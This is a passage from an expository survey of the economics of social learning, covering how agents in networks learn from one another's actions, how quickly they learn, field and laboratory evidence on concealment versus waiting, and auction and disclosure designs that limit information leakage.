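Bistritz and colleagues also computed equilibria for 11 players whose signals are right 90 per cent of the time. With δ = 0.999, missing a turn lowers a player's payoff by only about 1 per cent on average. At a lead of 2, players still follow their signals if two to five of them have nothing left to reveal. If more than five do, too little remains to be learned and they all buy. When signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, players follow them in more situations, since each signal is less informative.

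### How looking ahead can destroy information

Some results about repeated moves do not require computing an equilibrium in full. In *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) study agents who each receive one private signal at the start and then choose action 0 or 1 in every round. An agent earns 1 in each round that her action matches the state, but she sees only the past actions of her neighbours in a network, not her payoffs.

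Players who look ahead behave just like myopic ones in Migrow's symmetric pairs, but in a network they can learn less than myopic players do. Mossel and colleagues show this with an example they call "the mad king". A king sees, and is seen by, a small court, a regent and a very large number of people. The people see only the king. The regent also sees a bureaucracy, which is much larger than the court but has a fixed size.

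If everyone were myopic, the people would follow their signals in the first round. The king would see all their choices, become almost certain of the state and act on it, and everyone else would learn from him. With patient agents, there is an equilibrium in which this never happens:

1. In the first round, the people all choose 0, whatever their signals. The court and the bureaucracy follow their own signals.
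2. In the second round, the people choose 0 again. The king's choice now reflects what he learned from the court, and the regent's reflects what he learned from the bureaucracy.
3. In the third round, the king copies the regent's last choice, and the people copy the king's.
4. From then on, the people have the bureaucracy's information through the king, and they keep copying him.

The people choose 0 because the king threatens to choose 1 forever if any of them chooses 1 in the first two rounds, and they would then learn nothing from him. In the example, a person whose signal favours 1 thinks that 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being right. Choosing 0 therefore lowers her expected payoff by 0.46 in each of the two rounds. She accepts this loss because the king's later choices will be far more reliable than her own signal.

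The people never reveal their signals, so everyone ends up relying on the bureaucracy, which has a fixed chance of being wrong even if there are millions of people. The people distort their choices to keep access to what the king knows, not to keep him ignorant, since his knowing more would not hurt them.

Mossel and colleagues prove that this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own strategy, but they could not determine whether it is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The king's threat may not be credible, because if someone did choose 1, the king would probably not want to keep choosing 1 after learning that 0 was right. The example therefore shows that patience can block learning if agents believe such threats, but not whether it can do so without them.

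### Networks that learn anyway

Mossel and colleagues also find that agents learn in every equilibrium, including those that rely on threats, if the network is egalitarian. In an egalitarian network, each agent sees at most d others, and whenever one agent sees another, information can travel back from the first to the second in at most L steps, where d and L are fixed numbers.

The mad king's network breaks the first requirement, because the king sees all the people. The royal family network breaks the second. Everyone in a long line of people sees a few royals, but only one royal sees anyone in the line. After the first round, the people trust the royals' choices more than their own signals. If all the royals receive misleading signals, everyone copies their mistake forever, and the chance of this does not fall as the population grows.

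In an infinite, connected egalitarian network, everyone eventually settles on the right action with probability 1. In a finite one, the probability that everyone does so approaches 1 as the network grows. Both results hold for any discount factor below 1, even if no agent has strong evidence. In the standard model, by contrast, agents can herd on the wrong action unless some signals are arbitrarily strong. The proof assumes that signals vary smoothly enough that agents are never exactly indifferent at the start.

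An infinite grid in which each agent sees four neighbours shows why the result holds. For simplicity, we assume everyone follows the same strategy.

All the agents eventually agree. If an agent sees a neighbour choose the same action forever, that action must also be best for her given everything she learns. Mossel and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille. By some late round T, any given agent has almost certainly settled on her final action.

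Information travels one step per round, so if two agents are more than 2T steps apart, nothing that has influenced one of them by round T can have influenced the other. Their choices are therefore independent given the state. But their choices must also almost always match, which is possible only if each choice is almost certain once the state is fixed. The agents cannot choose the same action in both states, because that would be no better than guessing, and each could do better by following her own signal. So both almost always choose the right action.

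This argument doesn't show how long learning takes.

### A limit on speed

*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) studies the speed of learning when each agent receives a new private signal in every period. Each agent then learns the state eventually, even if she observes nobody else. If her chance of a mistake after t periods falls roughly as e^(−rt), then r is her speed of learning. If n agents could see all of one another's signals, each would learn n times as fast as she would alone.

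When agents can see only one another's actions, most of this gain disappears. Huang and colleagues consider networks in which information can travel from any agent to any other, directly or through others. In every equilibrium on such a network, the speed of learning is at most twice the most that a single signal can move the log-odds. This limit does not depend on the number of agents, the shape of the network or how patient the agents are.

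For example, a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time moves the log-odds by 2.2, so the speed of learning is at most 4.4. An agent alone learns at a speed of 0.51. A thousand agents who watch one another's actions therefore learn more slowly than ten who share their signals, and lose at least 99 per cent of the information in their signals.

The proof first shows that all agents learn at the same speed. An agent who sees a neighbour could always copy his latest action, so in equilibrium her mistakes must become rarer at least as fast as his. Since information can travel in both directions between any two agents, no agent can permanently learn faster than another.

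Even patient agents eventually become myopic. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and is 91 per cent sure which of two actions is right. Choosing the other one to see how her neighbours react would lower her expected payoff now by 0.82. Even if she learned the state for certain, she would gain only 0.09 in each later period, a total present value of 0.81. Once she is at least 91 per cent sure, she always chooses the action she thinks is right.

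If agents learned faster than the limit, their past actions would soon be such strong evidence that no agent's private signals could ever outweigh them. Everyone would ignore their own signals, so actions would stop revealing anything new. But then the evidence from actions could not keep growing so fast, which contradicts the assumption of faster learning. This resembles an information cascade, except that it slows learning instead of stopping it.

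An agent whom nobody watches can exceed the limit on learning speed. Suppose one agent sees everyone else, and the others see no one. They act only on their own signals, unaffected by the observer's choices, so each additional agent gives him another independent source of evidence, and his speed grows in proportion to their number. But the agents he watches learn no faster than they would alone, and Huang and colleagues prove that every finite network has at least one agent whose speed stays within the limit.

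The limit describes the long run, but agents can also learn slowly from the start. Huang and colleagues calculated exact error rates for myopic agents in a line, each of whom sees the agents on either side. In each of the first ten periods, an agent was right less often than she would have been in a group of five who shared their signals. It is unclear how soon the limit matters for patient agents.

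### Is strategic behaviour to blame?

The proof by Huang and colleagues assumes that agents are in equilibrium, so it cannot show whether they would learn faster if they stopped pursuing their own interests. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, lets a planner choose everyone's strategy and shows that, whatever the strategies, at least one agent learns no faster than a fixed limit.

With two states and equally accurate signals that are right with probability p, Brandl's limit is

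(2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

This is the average amount by which one signal moves the log-odds towards the truth. For signals that are right 90 per cent of the time, it is 1.76, well below the earlier limit of 4.4. On the networks that Huang and colleagues study, all agents learn equally fast in equilibrium, so the lower limit applies to every agent. In their example, a thousand agents therefore learn more slowly than four who share their signals.

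Suppose every agent learned very fast. If the state is Low, they would all choose the Low action in almost every late period. An agent would depart from this consensus only after a sequence of signals that is extremely unlikely in the Low state. Such a sequence is more likely in the High state, but only to a limited extent. If agents learn fast enough, departures are so rare that even in the High state there is a positive chance that everyone agrees on Low and nobody ever departs. Everyone would then be wrong forever, which contradicts the assumption that they learn.

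Brandl also shows that, if signals are independent across agents, a planner can get as close to the limit as she likes in a large enough group. When everyone sees everyone else, each agent simply follows her own signals if together they strongly favour one state, and otherwise copies the most popular action of the previous period. Most agents have strong evidence in any late period, so the most popular action is very likely to be right.

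The next table compares speeds for a thousand agents whose signals are right 75 per cent of the time.

| What the agents do | Speed of learning | Compared with one agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each learns alone | 0.144 | 1 |
| They watch actions, in equilibrium | 0.144 to 0.549 | 1 to 3.8 times |
| They watch actions and follow a planner | at most 0.549 for the slowest | at most 3.8 times |
| They see all signals | 144 | 1,000 times |

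An agent learning alone eventually reduces her chance of a mistake by about 13 per cent per period, compared with 42 per cent at the planner's limit. In equilibrium she cannot do worse than she would alone, because she could ignore the others.

The table gives little support to the claim that strategic behaviour makes group learning slow. When agents watch each other's actions instead of sharing signals, the speed of the slowest agent falls from 144 to at most 0.549, even if everyone obeys the planner. Self-interest can lower it by at most a further 0.4. This could still matter to the agents, since it might remove nearly three quarters of the speed the planner could achieve, but it explains very little of the total loss.

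Learning is slow because each agent has to use the same action to earn her payoff and to inform others. A variation of Brandl's model supports this explanation. Suppose each state has two equally good actions. An agent can then choose the state she thinks more likely and use her choice between its two actions to report her latest signal without lowering her payoff. If everyone sees everyone else, this is an equilibrium, and the agents learn as fast as if all signals were public.

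Self-interest does prevent some agents from accepting more mistakes so that others can learn faster. A planner could tell half of the thousand agents always to follow their latest signal, and the other half to learn from them. The first half would keep making mistakes a quarter of the time, but the second half would learn 500 times as fast as an agent alone. This cannot happen in equilibrium on the kind of network Huang and colleagues study, because anyone in the first half could do better by copying someone in the second.

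The planner's fairer strategies are not an equilibrium either, because an agent would do better by copying the most popular action in every period, even when her own signals are strong. If everyone did so, actions would reveal nothing new. Brandl leaves open whether any equilibrium on any network lets every agent learn faster than she would alone.

Strategic behaviour can matter much more when signals do not keep arriving. In the mad king's network, each person has only one signal and could usefully reveal it only in the first round. In that round, myopic agents would reveal almost everything the king needs to know, whereas patient agents choose 0.

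## Telling from data whether agents hide or merely wait

A late or contrary choice does not show why an agent made it. A firm that leaves an oil lease undrilled for four years may be hiding its geologists' opinion from the neighbours, waiting for them to drill first, or just moving slowly. Depending on the explanation, the firm should respond differently when the neighbours see more of it, or when it sees more of them.

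| Change | Agent that hides | Agent that waits to learn | Caution or plain mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers can now see its actions | uses its information less, or acts later | no direct effect | no effect |
| Observers can no longer respond | uses its information openly | no direct effect | no effect |
| It can see more of what others do | no direct effect | waits longer, if what it sees is useful | no effect |

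The effects marked "no direct effect" can still occur indirectly, because the other agents may change their behaviour too. The direction of a response also matters, because people who want to inform their successors follow their own signals more closely when observed. March and Ziegelmeyer's participants did this.

A clean test would change what others see of the agent without changing what the agent sees of them. This is hard to arrange outside a laboratory, because if a firm can watch its neighbours, they can usually watch it too. There is reasonable evidence that people wait to learn, but very little from real markets that they deliberately hide their beliefs. The 2002 change in American rules on reporting insider trades came close to a clean test, but Kim and Choi used it only to study trading costs.

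### Informed players who face an observer

The clearest evidence of hiding comes from a laboratory experiment in Strasbourg. In *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) had pairs of subjects play repeated games of the kind that Aumann and Maschler analysed. One was the matching game with every payoff multiplied by ten, where a patient informed player does best never to use her information. Thirty-three pairs played this game 20 times each, four times at each length from one to five rounds. The informed player knew the state from the start, so she had nothing to learn by waiting.

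The table shows how often informed players took their myopic action, the one that fits the true state.

| Length of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 97% | | | | |
| 2 rounds | 89% | 98% | | | |
| 3 rounds | 79% | 87% | 95% | | |
| 4 rounds | 73% | 73% | 89% | 98% | |
| 5 rounds | 58% | 71% | 74% | 85% | 98% |

In theory, the figure should be about 50 per cent in every round except the last, when it should be 100 per cent because the observer can no longer respond. In a control group of 23 pairs, where neither player knew the state, the figure stayed between 43 and 57 per cent.

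Informed players hid more when the observer had more rounds left to exploit a leak, and almost stopped hiding when he had none. General caution would not produce this pattern. Jacquemet and Koessler also ran a game in which the best strategy was to reveal the state, and informed players took the revealing action at least 94 per cent of the time in every round, whatever the game's length. This suggests that the extra hiding in longer games was not just error caused by confusion.

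The subjects still hid too little. In five-round games, they earned an average of 2.65 per round, though the best strategy would have guaranteed 3.07. Hiding worked when they did it. If an informed player had mostly taken the wrong action so far, her observer earned an average of 4.0 out of 10 in the next round, compared with 7.8 if she had mostly taken the right one. Jacquemet and Koessler note that Feltovich had already found the same overuse of information in a two-round version.

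Subjects also didn't fully adjust their play to the game. In the three-column game, the informed player should take her myopic action three quarters of the time before the last round. In games of at least three rounds, subjects took it between 66 and 89 per cent of the time. They took it about as often in the matching game, where they should have taken it less. They may have been following a rough rule, such as mixing in some wrong choices whenever the game is long.

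This design separates hiding from learning, but the observer always sees the informed player's choices, so the last round, in which being seen does no harm, substitutes for a true hidden-action benchmark. The games were also zero-sum, which made the motive to hide as strong as possible. The results show that people will hide information when they clearly profit from it, but not how often they do so in other settings.

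### When subjects have nothing to hide

Most experiments on social learning give subjects no reason to conceal anything. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), 606 subjects in 31 sessions guessed in each of 20 rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. After each guess, they received a new signal that was right 60 per cent of the time. Each subject earned $20 if one of her guesses, chosen at random, was right and $5 if it was wrong, so nobody lost money when others learned from her.

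Some subjects saw only their own signals. Others also saw the past guesses of the seven other people in their group, and were right more often, by about 5 percentage points in the early rounds and nearly 10 in the later ones.

Seeing one another's guesses raised subjects' accuracy by about 5 points even when everyone could already see all eight people's signals. The guesses then contained no new evidence, and they could have hurt accuracy if subjects had left the counting to others or followed a mistaken herd. Subjects relied on one another mainly when the numbers of red and green signals were close, which was when they made most of their own mistakes.

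In both comparisons, subjects who could see others' guesses also had their own guesses shown to others. Their pay gave them no reason to hide, so the improvement almost certainly came from seeing others' guesses. But for the same reason, the experiment cannot show how people behave when being seen puts them at a disadvantage.

It does show how often people contradict their own evidence by mistake. When subjects could see all the signals but no guesses, nobody could learn anything from another subject's choice. Subjects still went against the majority of signals 27 per cent of the time when the signals were fairly evenly split. An analyst who treated every contrary choice as deliberate would have mistaken these errors for concealment.

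Agranov and colleagues also describe an experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) in which both members of a pair, only one, or neither could see the other's actions. The quality of guesses did not differ significantly between these conditions. A test for hiding needs one-way observation because it makes a player visible without showing her anything more. Combining it with payoffs that make leakage costly would test for hiding directly.

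### Experiments on when to act

Other experiments let subjects choose when to act, as in Chamley and Gale's waiting game. In Çelen and Hyndman (2012), *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, two subjects had three stages in which to choose between a safe action and an irreversible risky one. A subject who waited could see what the other had done, and subjects did delay.

Delay alone does not prove that people understand what they gain by it. In *Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games*, Ivanov, Levin and Peck (2012) found that subjects responded sensibly to their own information and to others' investments, but departed substantially from equilibrium. Some departures looked like random error. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the others, which were systematic, to a failure to grasp subtler features of the game.

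Early investment can also affect others without teaching them anything. In *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information*, each player's investment reveals good news and removes the other player's doubt about whether the investor will take part. The experiment separated the two effects and found that learning the good news influenced behaviour more. Players in such a game want others to invest, so they have a reason to reveal good news rather than hide it.

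A natural way to test for waiting is to vary how many people an agent can watch, but the results are easy to misread. In Mermer, Onderstal and Sonnemans (2023), *Can Communication Mitigate Strategic Delays in Investment Timing?*, 160 participants chose a time between 0 and 100 to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad, where 100 meant never investing. Whoever invested first paid the cost, and everyone in the group benefited if the project was good. Participants had no private signals, so the only strategic reason to wait was to let someone else go first.

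In equilibrium, each person should wait longer in a group of four than in a pair, by enough that the first investment also comes later, at a predicted time of 43 rather than 33. When participants could not talk beforehand, the first investment instead came earlier in groups of four, at an average time of 22, compared with 42 in pairs.

Individuals chose similar times in both group sizes. The first investment came earlier in groups of four than in groups of two largely because the earliest of four choices tends to be earlier than the earliest of two. Some people were also more willing than others to go first, and a larger group was more likely to include one of them. An analyst who recorded only the first investment in each group would wrongly conclude that people wait less when they have more people to watch.

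### Late bidding in online auctions

Many bidders in online auctions wait until the last minute, and experts have a reason to do so. If a known dealer bids early on an antique, others may conclude that it is valuable and outbid her. A last-minute bid gives them no time to respond.

Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, tested this by comparing two auction sites with different closing rules. An eBay auction ended at a fixed time. On Amazon, a bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without another bid, so rivals could always reply. On both sites, a bidder could enter her maximum in advance, and the site raised her bid only as far as necessary.

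The sample covered 480 auctions and 2,279 bidders between October 1999 and January 2000. The table shows how many auctions received their last bid in the final five minutes. For Amazon, this means the five minutes before the deadline that applied when the bid was placed.

| | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques | 59% | about 3% |

Procrastination and a habit of searching for auctions about to end would affect both sites equally, so they don't explain the gap. Neither does inexperience, because more experienced bidders bid later on eBay and, if anything, earlier on Amazon. Bidders evidently responded to whether their rivals had time to reply.

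Bidders may also bid late for reasons other than hiding information. Some people raise their bid whenever someone outbids them, and a last-minute bid can win before they respond. Late bidding can also be a form of tacit collusion. *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2006) models auctions in which very late bids sometimes fail to register. If everyone bids late in such an auction, some bids are lost and the winner pays less.

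Neither of these motives requires a bidder to know anything useful to others. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) compared the closing rules in a laboratory using artificial goods. Each subject knew exactly what the good was worth to her, whatever others bid. According to Roth and Ockenfels, who cite an early draft, the experiment reproduced the difference between the two sites. A fixed deadline is therefore enough to cause late bidding even when there is no expertise to protect.

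That leaves the comparison between antiques, where expertise matters more, and computers. On eBay, late last bids were 19 percentage points more common for antiques than for computers, while Amazon showed no significant difference. A sentence in the article's conclusion reverses the two categories, but the data and regressions all show later bidding for antiques. Buyers and sellers chose which site to use, so some of the gap between the sites may reflect different people.

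Even the 19 points do not measure hiding alone, because someone unsure what an antique is worth may also bid late, after seeing what others offer. Amazon's automatic extension let her bid early and still revise her bid after any late one, so it removed both reasons to wait.

Roth and Ockenfels also sent a questionnaire to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay, and a fifth replied. Of those who answered the question, 88 per cent said they knew early on what they were willing to pay, which suggests that most were not waiting to learn. There is direct testimony of deliberate hiding from only about seven people, or 10 per cent of respondents, who said they bid late to avoid sharing information. Most of them were experienced antiques bidders, and one explained that an expert who bids early has "authenticated the item for free".

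A sharper test would keep the fixed deadline but conceal bidders' identities. Experts would then have less reason to wait, since rivals could learn less about an antique from an anonymous bid, while people trying to avoid bidding wars would have as much reason to wait as before.

### Drilling on neighbouring oil leases

Oil exploration provides much field evidence on waiting. In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter (1996) studied 2,255 leases off Texas and Louisiana that the American government auctioned between 1954 and 1979. A firm lost its lease if it did not start exploring within five years. An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and about half of the leases that firms explored produced nothing. Because neighbouring leases often share geology, a firm could learn a lot from a neighbour's well.

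The theory comes from a 1989 model by Hendricks and Kovenock, which Santugini (2009) explains in *Step-by-Step Explanation of Hendricks and Kovenock (1989)'s Model of Social Learning*. Two firms each have a private signal about a common pool of oil and can drill in either of two periods. A firm drills in the first period only if its signal is well above the level at which drilling becomes profitable. A firm with a moderately good signal waits to see what the other does.

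Hendricks and Porter calculated how much waiting to expect over a full lease. They put the average profit from drilling at $3.65 million, so at an interest rate of 1 per cent a quarter, waiting one quarter costs about $37,000. If the neighbour drills first and finds nothing, the firm can save the $1.5 million cost of its own well. With an even chance of a dry hole, seeing the neighbour's result first is worth about $750,000. A firm is therefore indifferent between drilling and waiting if its neighbour has about a 5 per cent chance of drilling in the current quarter. If both firms drill with that probability each quarter, there is a 15 per cent chance that neither drills before the last quarter of the lease.

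The next table shows the percentage of still undrilled leases that firms began to explore each year. It compares small groups of leases, sold in the same area and year, with large ones.

| Leases in the group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| More than 20 | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

Drilling slows for several years and then surges just before the leases expire. The slowdown is easy to explain, since firms drill their most promising leases first. The final surge is harder to explain without strategic delay. Oil and gas prices barely moved for most of the period, so a firm with a profitable lease and no neighbours would have had little reason to wait. Firms never drilled 24.3 per cent of the leases, although they had paid an average of nearly $3 million for each of these.

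Mere procrastination can also produce a surge at a deadline, so the better evidence is how the influences on firms' drilling changed over time. In the first year, a firm was much more likely to drill a lease if it had bid a high price for it. By the last year, its bid no longer predicted whether it would drill, and what had happened on nearby leases mattered more. The leases that firms left until the final year also yielded fewer discoveries and smaller revenues.

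Other results fit less well. The estimates suggest that the mere fact that someone had drilled nearby encouraged firms more than successful wells did, whereas firms learning from their neighbours' results should have responded more to success. Hendricks and Porter acknowledge that these estimates support information spillovers less strongly than one might expect. Firms may have learned of results only after a lag, or inferred from a neighbour's decision to drill that the neighbour had good private information.

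The most direct test is whether firms waited longer when they had more neighbours to watch, and the table shows no clear sign of this. Hendricks and Porter instead take the similarity between small and large groups as evidence that neighbours did not coordinate their drilling, because coordinated firms would have finished small groups well before the leases expired. Firms do seem to have stopped earlier in some of the smallest groups, but the last of a few wells is likely to come earlier than the last of many, just as the first of four investments came early in the laboratory. Drilling also started somewhat sooner where a few firms held most of the leases, as the theory predicts, but the effect was not statistically significant.

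The data provide almost no evidence about hiding. A firm that postpones drilling keeps its own opinion private and also sees its neighbours' results, so either motive would lead to the same delay. Nothing in the sample made one firm's drilling harder to see while leaving its view of others unchanged. Hendricks and Porter suggest, but do not test, that firms avoided coordinating because they would have lost an advantage in future auctions by sharing their interpretations of seismic data. This is also a plausible motive for hiding.

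### Firms with more peers to learn from

*Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* (2022) comes closer to the test that the drilling data could not provide. It uses local differences from the 1800s that still affect how many peers a firm can learn from. Because these differences long predate current investment decisions, they help separate the effect of having more peers from other reasons firms in some places might invest late.

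The study finds that firms delay projects because they expect to learn from their peers. The effect is strongest when waiting costs little, expected profit is low and the peers' information is more relevant. Waiting helps firms choose better projects, but the cost of delay offsets the gain, much as in Chamley and Gale's model.

Ordinary caution would not make a firm's delay depend on how many peers it had. Hiding might, because a firm with more peers to watch may also have more peers watching it. But firms delayed marginal projects most, which counts against hiding as the explanation. A firm protecting a valuable opportunity should have most to hide when the project looks very profitable, while a firm considering a marginal project has more to gain from learning.

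Researchers could fully separate the two motives only with data on firms whose projects their peers could not see. If these firms waited as long as firms whose projects were visible and who could observe their peers equally well, concealment could not explain the delay.

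## Changing the rules so that observation does less harm

Auctioneers, regulators and review sites can often decide who sees an action and when. They can hide actions, make everyone act at the same time, blur what observers see, pay people to share what they know, or require them to share it. Which of these helps depends on why people were holding back.

### Hiding actions and moving at once

Hiding an action removes the actor's reason to disguise it, but observers then learn nothing from it. This does the least harm when they were learning nothing anyway, as in the earlier entry example with g = 0.5, where hiding the choice would raise the actor's payoff from 1.25 to 1.40 without lowering the rival's. In the standard model, however, hiding actions would lower a late mover's chance of being right from 84 to 70 per cent.

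When everyone moves at once, as in a sealed-bid auction, choices stay hidden until all of them are in. Nobody can respond within the round, so nobody needs to disguise a choice to prevent such a response. An agent who will meet the same people again may still disguise a choice, because the others see it afterward. Moving at once also stops people from learning from those who would have gone first.

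Both rules fail if people can get around them. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) describes how some bidders in online auctions intercept other people's bids on the network. It also notes that new orders on a blockchain are public before the system records them, so fast traders can see an order and place their own first.

In a 2025 draft, Häfner, Pycia and Zeng analyze how one such leak affects a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Two bidders each have a private value for the object, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If neither sees the other's bid, each bids half her value, the bidder with the higher value wins, and the seller earns 1/3 on average.

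Now suppose the second bidder sees the first bid before choosing her own, and wins ties. She matches the bid if the object is worth at least that much to her, and otherwise lets it go. The first bidder still does best by bidding half her value, but she now loses a quarter of the time to someone who values the object less. Her expected profit halves, from 1/6 to 1/12. The seller's revenue falls to 1/4, because the winner always pays the first bidder's bid. (The draft gives 1/6, which does not follow from these strategies.)

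### Rules that survive a leak

Häfner and colleagues look for rules that work even when moves meant to be simultaneous become visible. They use "leakage" to mean that a player sees another's move in time to respond, whether or not the move reveals anything about the other's private signal.

Under their definition, an equilibrium of the game without leaks is leakage-proof if players would keep to it under every pattern of who sees whom, even when they are unsure of the pattern. More exactly, for each pattern there must be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which a player who has followed her original strategy so far continues to follow it, whatever leaked moves she sees.

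Häfner and colleagues prove that it is enough to check one case instead of every pattern. Suppose a player sees all the others' moves, past and current, and revises her beliefs about their private information accordingly. The equilibrium is leakage-proof if she would still choose the same action after every combination of moves that can arise in equilibrium, and if the same is true of every other player.

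A designer who wants players' expected payoffs to stay the same whatever leaks needs an equilibrium in which even a player who sees everything can't gain by responding to it. Suppose leaks are extremely rare, but when one happens, a single player sees everything. Because leaks are so rare, the others play almost as if they were impossible. If the player who sees the leak could gain by responding to it, her payoff would be higher than without the leak.

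Ex-post incentive compatibility instead requires that a player still be content with her strategy if she learns the others' private information, not their moves. The table compares the two requirements, assuming that each bidder knows what the object is worth to her.

| Game | Content after learning others' private information | Content after seeing others' moves |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price or ascending auction | yes | yes |
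| Dutch auction, one bidder asked at a time | no | yes |
| First-price auction | no | no |
| Matching pennies | yes | no |

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A bidder does best by bidding her true value whatever the others bid, so seeing their bids gives her no reason to change her own.

In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. If the seller asks bidders one at a time at each price, no two moves are simultaneous, so there is no hidden move to leak. But a bidder who knew that her rivals placed a low value on the object would still let the price fall further before accepting. Dutch and first-price auctions are strategically equivalent without leaks, so a seller who relied on that equivalence when choosing between them could overlook the difference that leaks make.

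In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Neither has any private information to reveal, and each does best to choose by tossing a coin. But a player who saw the result of the other's toss before choosing would win every time. Randomising, which protected the informed player in Aumann and Maschler's games, therefore does not protect a player whose opponent sees the result before moving.

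A leakage-proof auction of a single object can earn the seller as much on average as the best auction could if nothing leaked. With several units, it can earn more than any auction in which each bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In one example with two bidders and two units, the best auction with such strategies earns 4.22. A leakage-proof auction in which the seller asks the bidders four yes-or-no questions in public, one at a time, earns 4.24, the most any auction could earn without leaks.

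These auction results do not cover bidders who learn from one another what the object is worth. When bidders do learn this way, as in the antiques auctions on eBay, the second-price auction may no longer be leakage-proof, and an expert still has a reason to bid late.

### Adding noise

A designer can let observers see actions but make what they see unreliable. In the entry example, suppose a chance device shows the rival the opposite of the actor's choice a quarter of the time. The choice then has only half its former effect on whether the rival enters, and the actor goes back to following its signal. But the rival still enters whenever it sees H. This much noise therefore ends the distortion but leaves the actor worse off, earning 1.15 instead of the 1.25 it earned by hiding its signal under clear observation. If the device reverses at least a third of the choices, what the rival sees never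 justifies entry, and the actor earns 1.40, as if it were unobserved.

Noise can also reassure people who do not mind what others conclude about the state but fear what their reports will reveal about them. *Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning* (Liu and Rahimian, 2025) gives the example of employees reporting in turn on whether an AI tool helps them work. An honest report might reveal that an employee is struggling or that her job would be easy to automate. The employer therefore has the reporting software reverse some recommendations at random before anyone sees them. Everyone knows how often this happens, but not which reports it affects.

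If the software reverses a share u of reports, the privacy loss from reporting is ln((1 − u)/u). A larger u adds noise and reduces the loss, and an employee reports only if the loss is within her personal tolerance. Once a cascade begins, the employer stops collecting reports and follows the majority.

The next table shows what Liu and Rahimian's formulas give when signals are right 70 per cent of the time and employees' tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and 5.

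| Reports reversed | Final decision correct | Reports needed | Employees approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84% | 3.4 | nobody would report |
| 5% | 82% | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 79% | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 73% | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 77% | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| 30% | 72% | 8.4 | 10.1 |

More noise usually makes the decision worse, but going from 20 to 25 per cent improves it. At 20 per cent, a lead of two reports outweighs one private signal, so a cascade begins once one option is ahead by two. At 25 per cent it takes a lead of three, so more employees use their own evidence before the cascade starts. The decision is never as accurate as it would be if everyone reported without noise, so when there are two possible signals, the case for noise depends on getting people to report at all. If approaching each employee counts as a loss of one percentage point of accuracy, the best choice in this example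 is to reverse about 6 per cent of reports.

The calculation assumes that an employee's tolerance is unrelated to what she has found. If the employees the tool has failed are also the most reluctant to say so, the reports will be biased in its favour. Noise then has the further benefit of bringing in the missing evidence.

### When noise speeds up learning

Noise can make later agents learn faster when signals vary continuously in strength. Liu and Rahimian study normally distributed signals, which can be arbitrarily strong. Without noise, later agents learn very slowly because once the social belief strongly favours High, almost everyone recommends High in either state, so one more such recommendation reveals very little.

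The software reverses recommendations more often when the employee's signal is close to the point where she would have changed her mind. Suppose the consensus favours High. If the state is High, most signals support the consensus and lie far from that point, so the software reverses few recommendations. If the state is Low, signals lie closer to that point and the software reverses more. Dissenting reports are therefore more common when the consensus is wrong, so their absence is better evidence that the consensus is right.

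The table shows how the social log-odds eventually grow with the number of reports, n. The last column gives roughly how many reports it takes to double the log-odds reached after the first thousand.

| What later agents see | Log-odds grow like | Reports needed to double them |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations without noise | √(log n) | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Recommendations with the same privacy level for all | log n | 1,000,000 |
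| Recommendations with privacy levels spread evenly from 0 to 1 | n^(1/4) | 16,000 |
| The signals themselves | n | 2,000 |

Mixed privacy levels help because the employees with the most protection still sometimes dissent even when the consensus is strong, and they do so more often when it is wrong. Reversing a fixed share of recommendations would also let the social belief reach the truth, but individual reports would never become reliable.

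The comparison concerns the long run and does not show that noise helps the first few employees. Even with the better software, the number of wrong reports grows without limit if reporting never stops. The software also needs the strength of each employee's signal, so employees have to trust it with the information they want to protect. The model assumes that employees give the software their honest opinion, but someone who wants to mislead her colleagues could enter a false one.

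### Paying people to report

*(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure* (Bénabou and Vellodi, 2025) cites surveys finding that only about 10 per cent of consumers regularly leave reviews. Making reviewing easier or paying for it removes the burden of reporting, but people may also keep quiet for the sake of those who come after them.

In Bénabou and Vellodi's model, three customers decide in turn whether to try a product of unknown quality. Each thinks only of herself when buying. Afterwards, with probability α, she can post a review, and in deciding whether to do so she thinks only of later customers. She can post her true experience or nothing.

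The customers are Ann, Bob and Carol. A good product is worth 1 on average, a bad one is worth 0, and the price is 0.5, so a customer buys if she thinks the product is at least as likely to be good as bad. A mildly disappointing experience leaves Ann 45 per cent sure the product is good. If she posts about it, neither Bob nor Carol buys. If she says nothing, Bob still buys, as long as he attributes her silence mainly to her not having had a chance to post.

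Ann expects Bob to lose 0.05 by buying, but his experience could help Carol. Suppose it indicates the product's quality correctly 80 per cent of the time. If Bob posts it, Carol buys only after good news, which is worth 0.125 to her on average. If he can't post, she buys anyway and expects to lose 0.05. When α is 0.8, Ann's silence therefore gives the other two a total expected gain of

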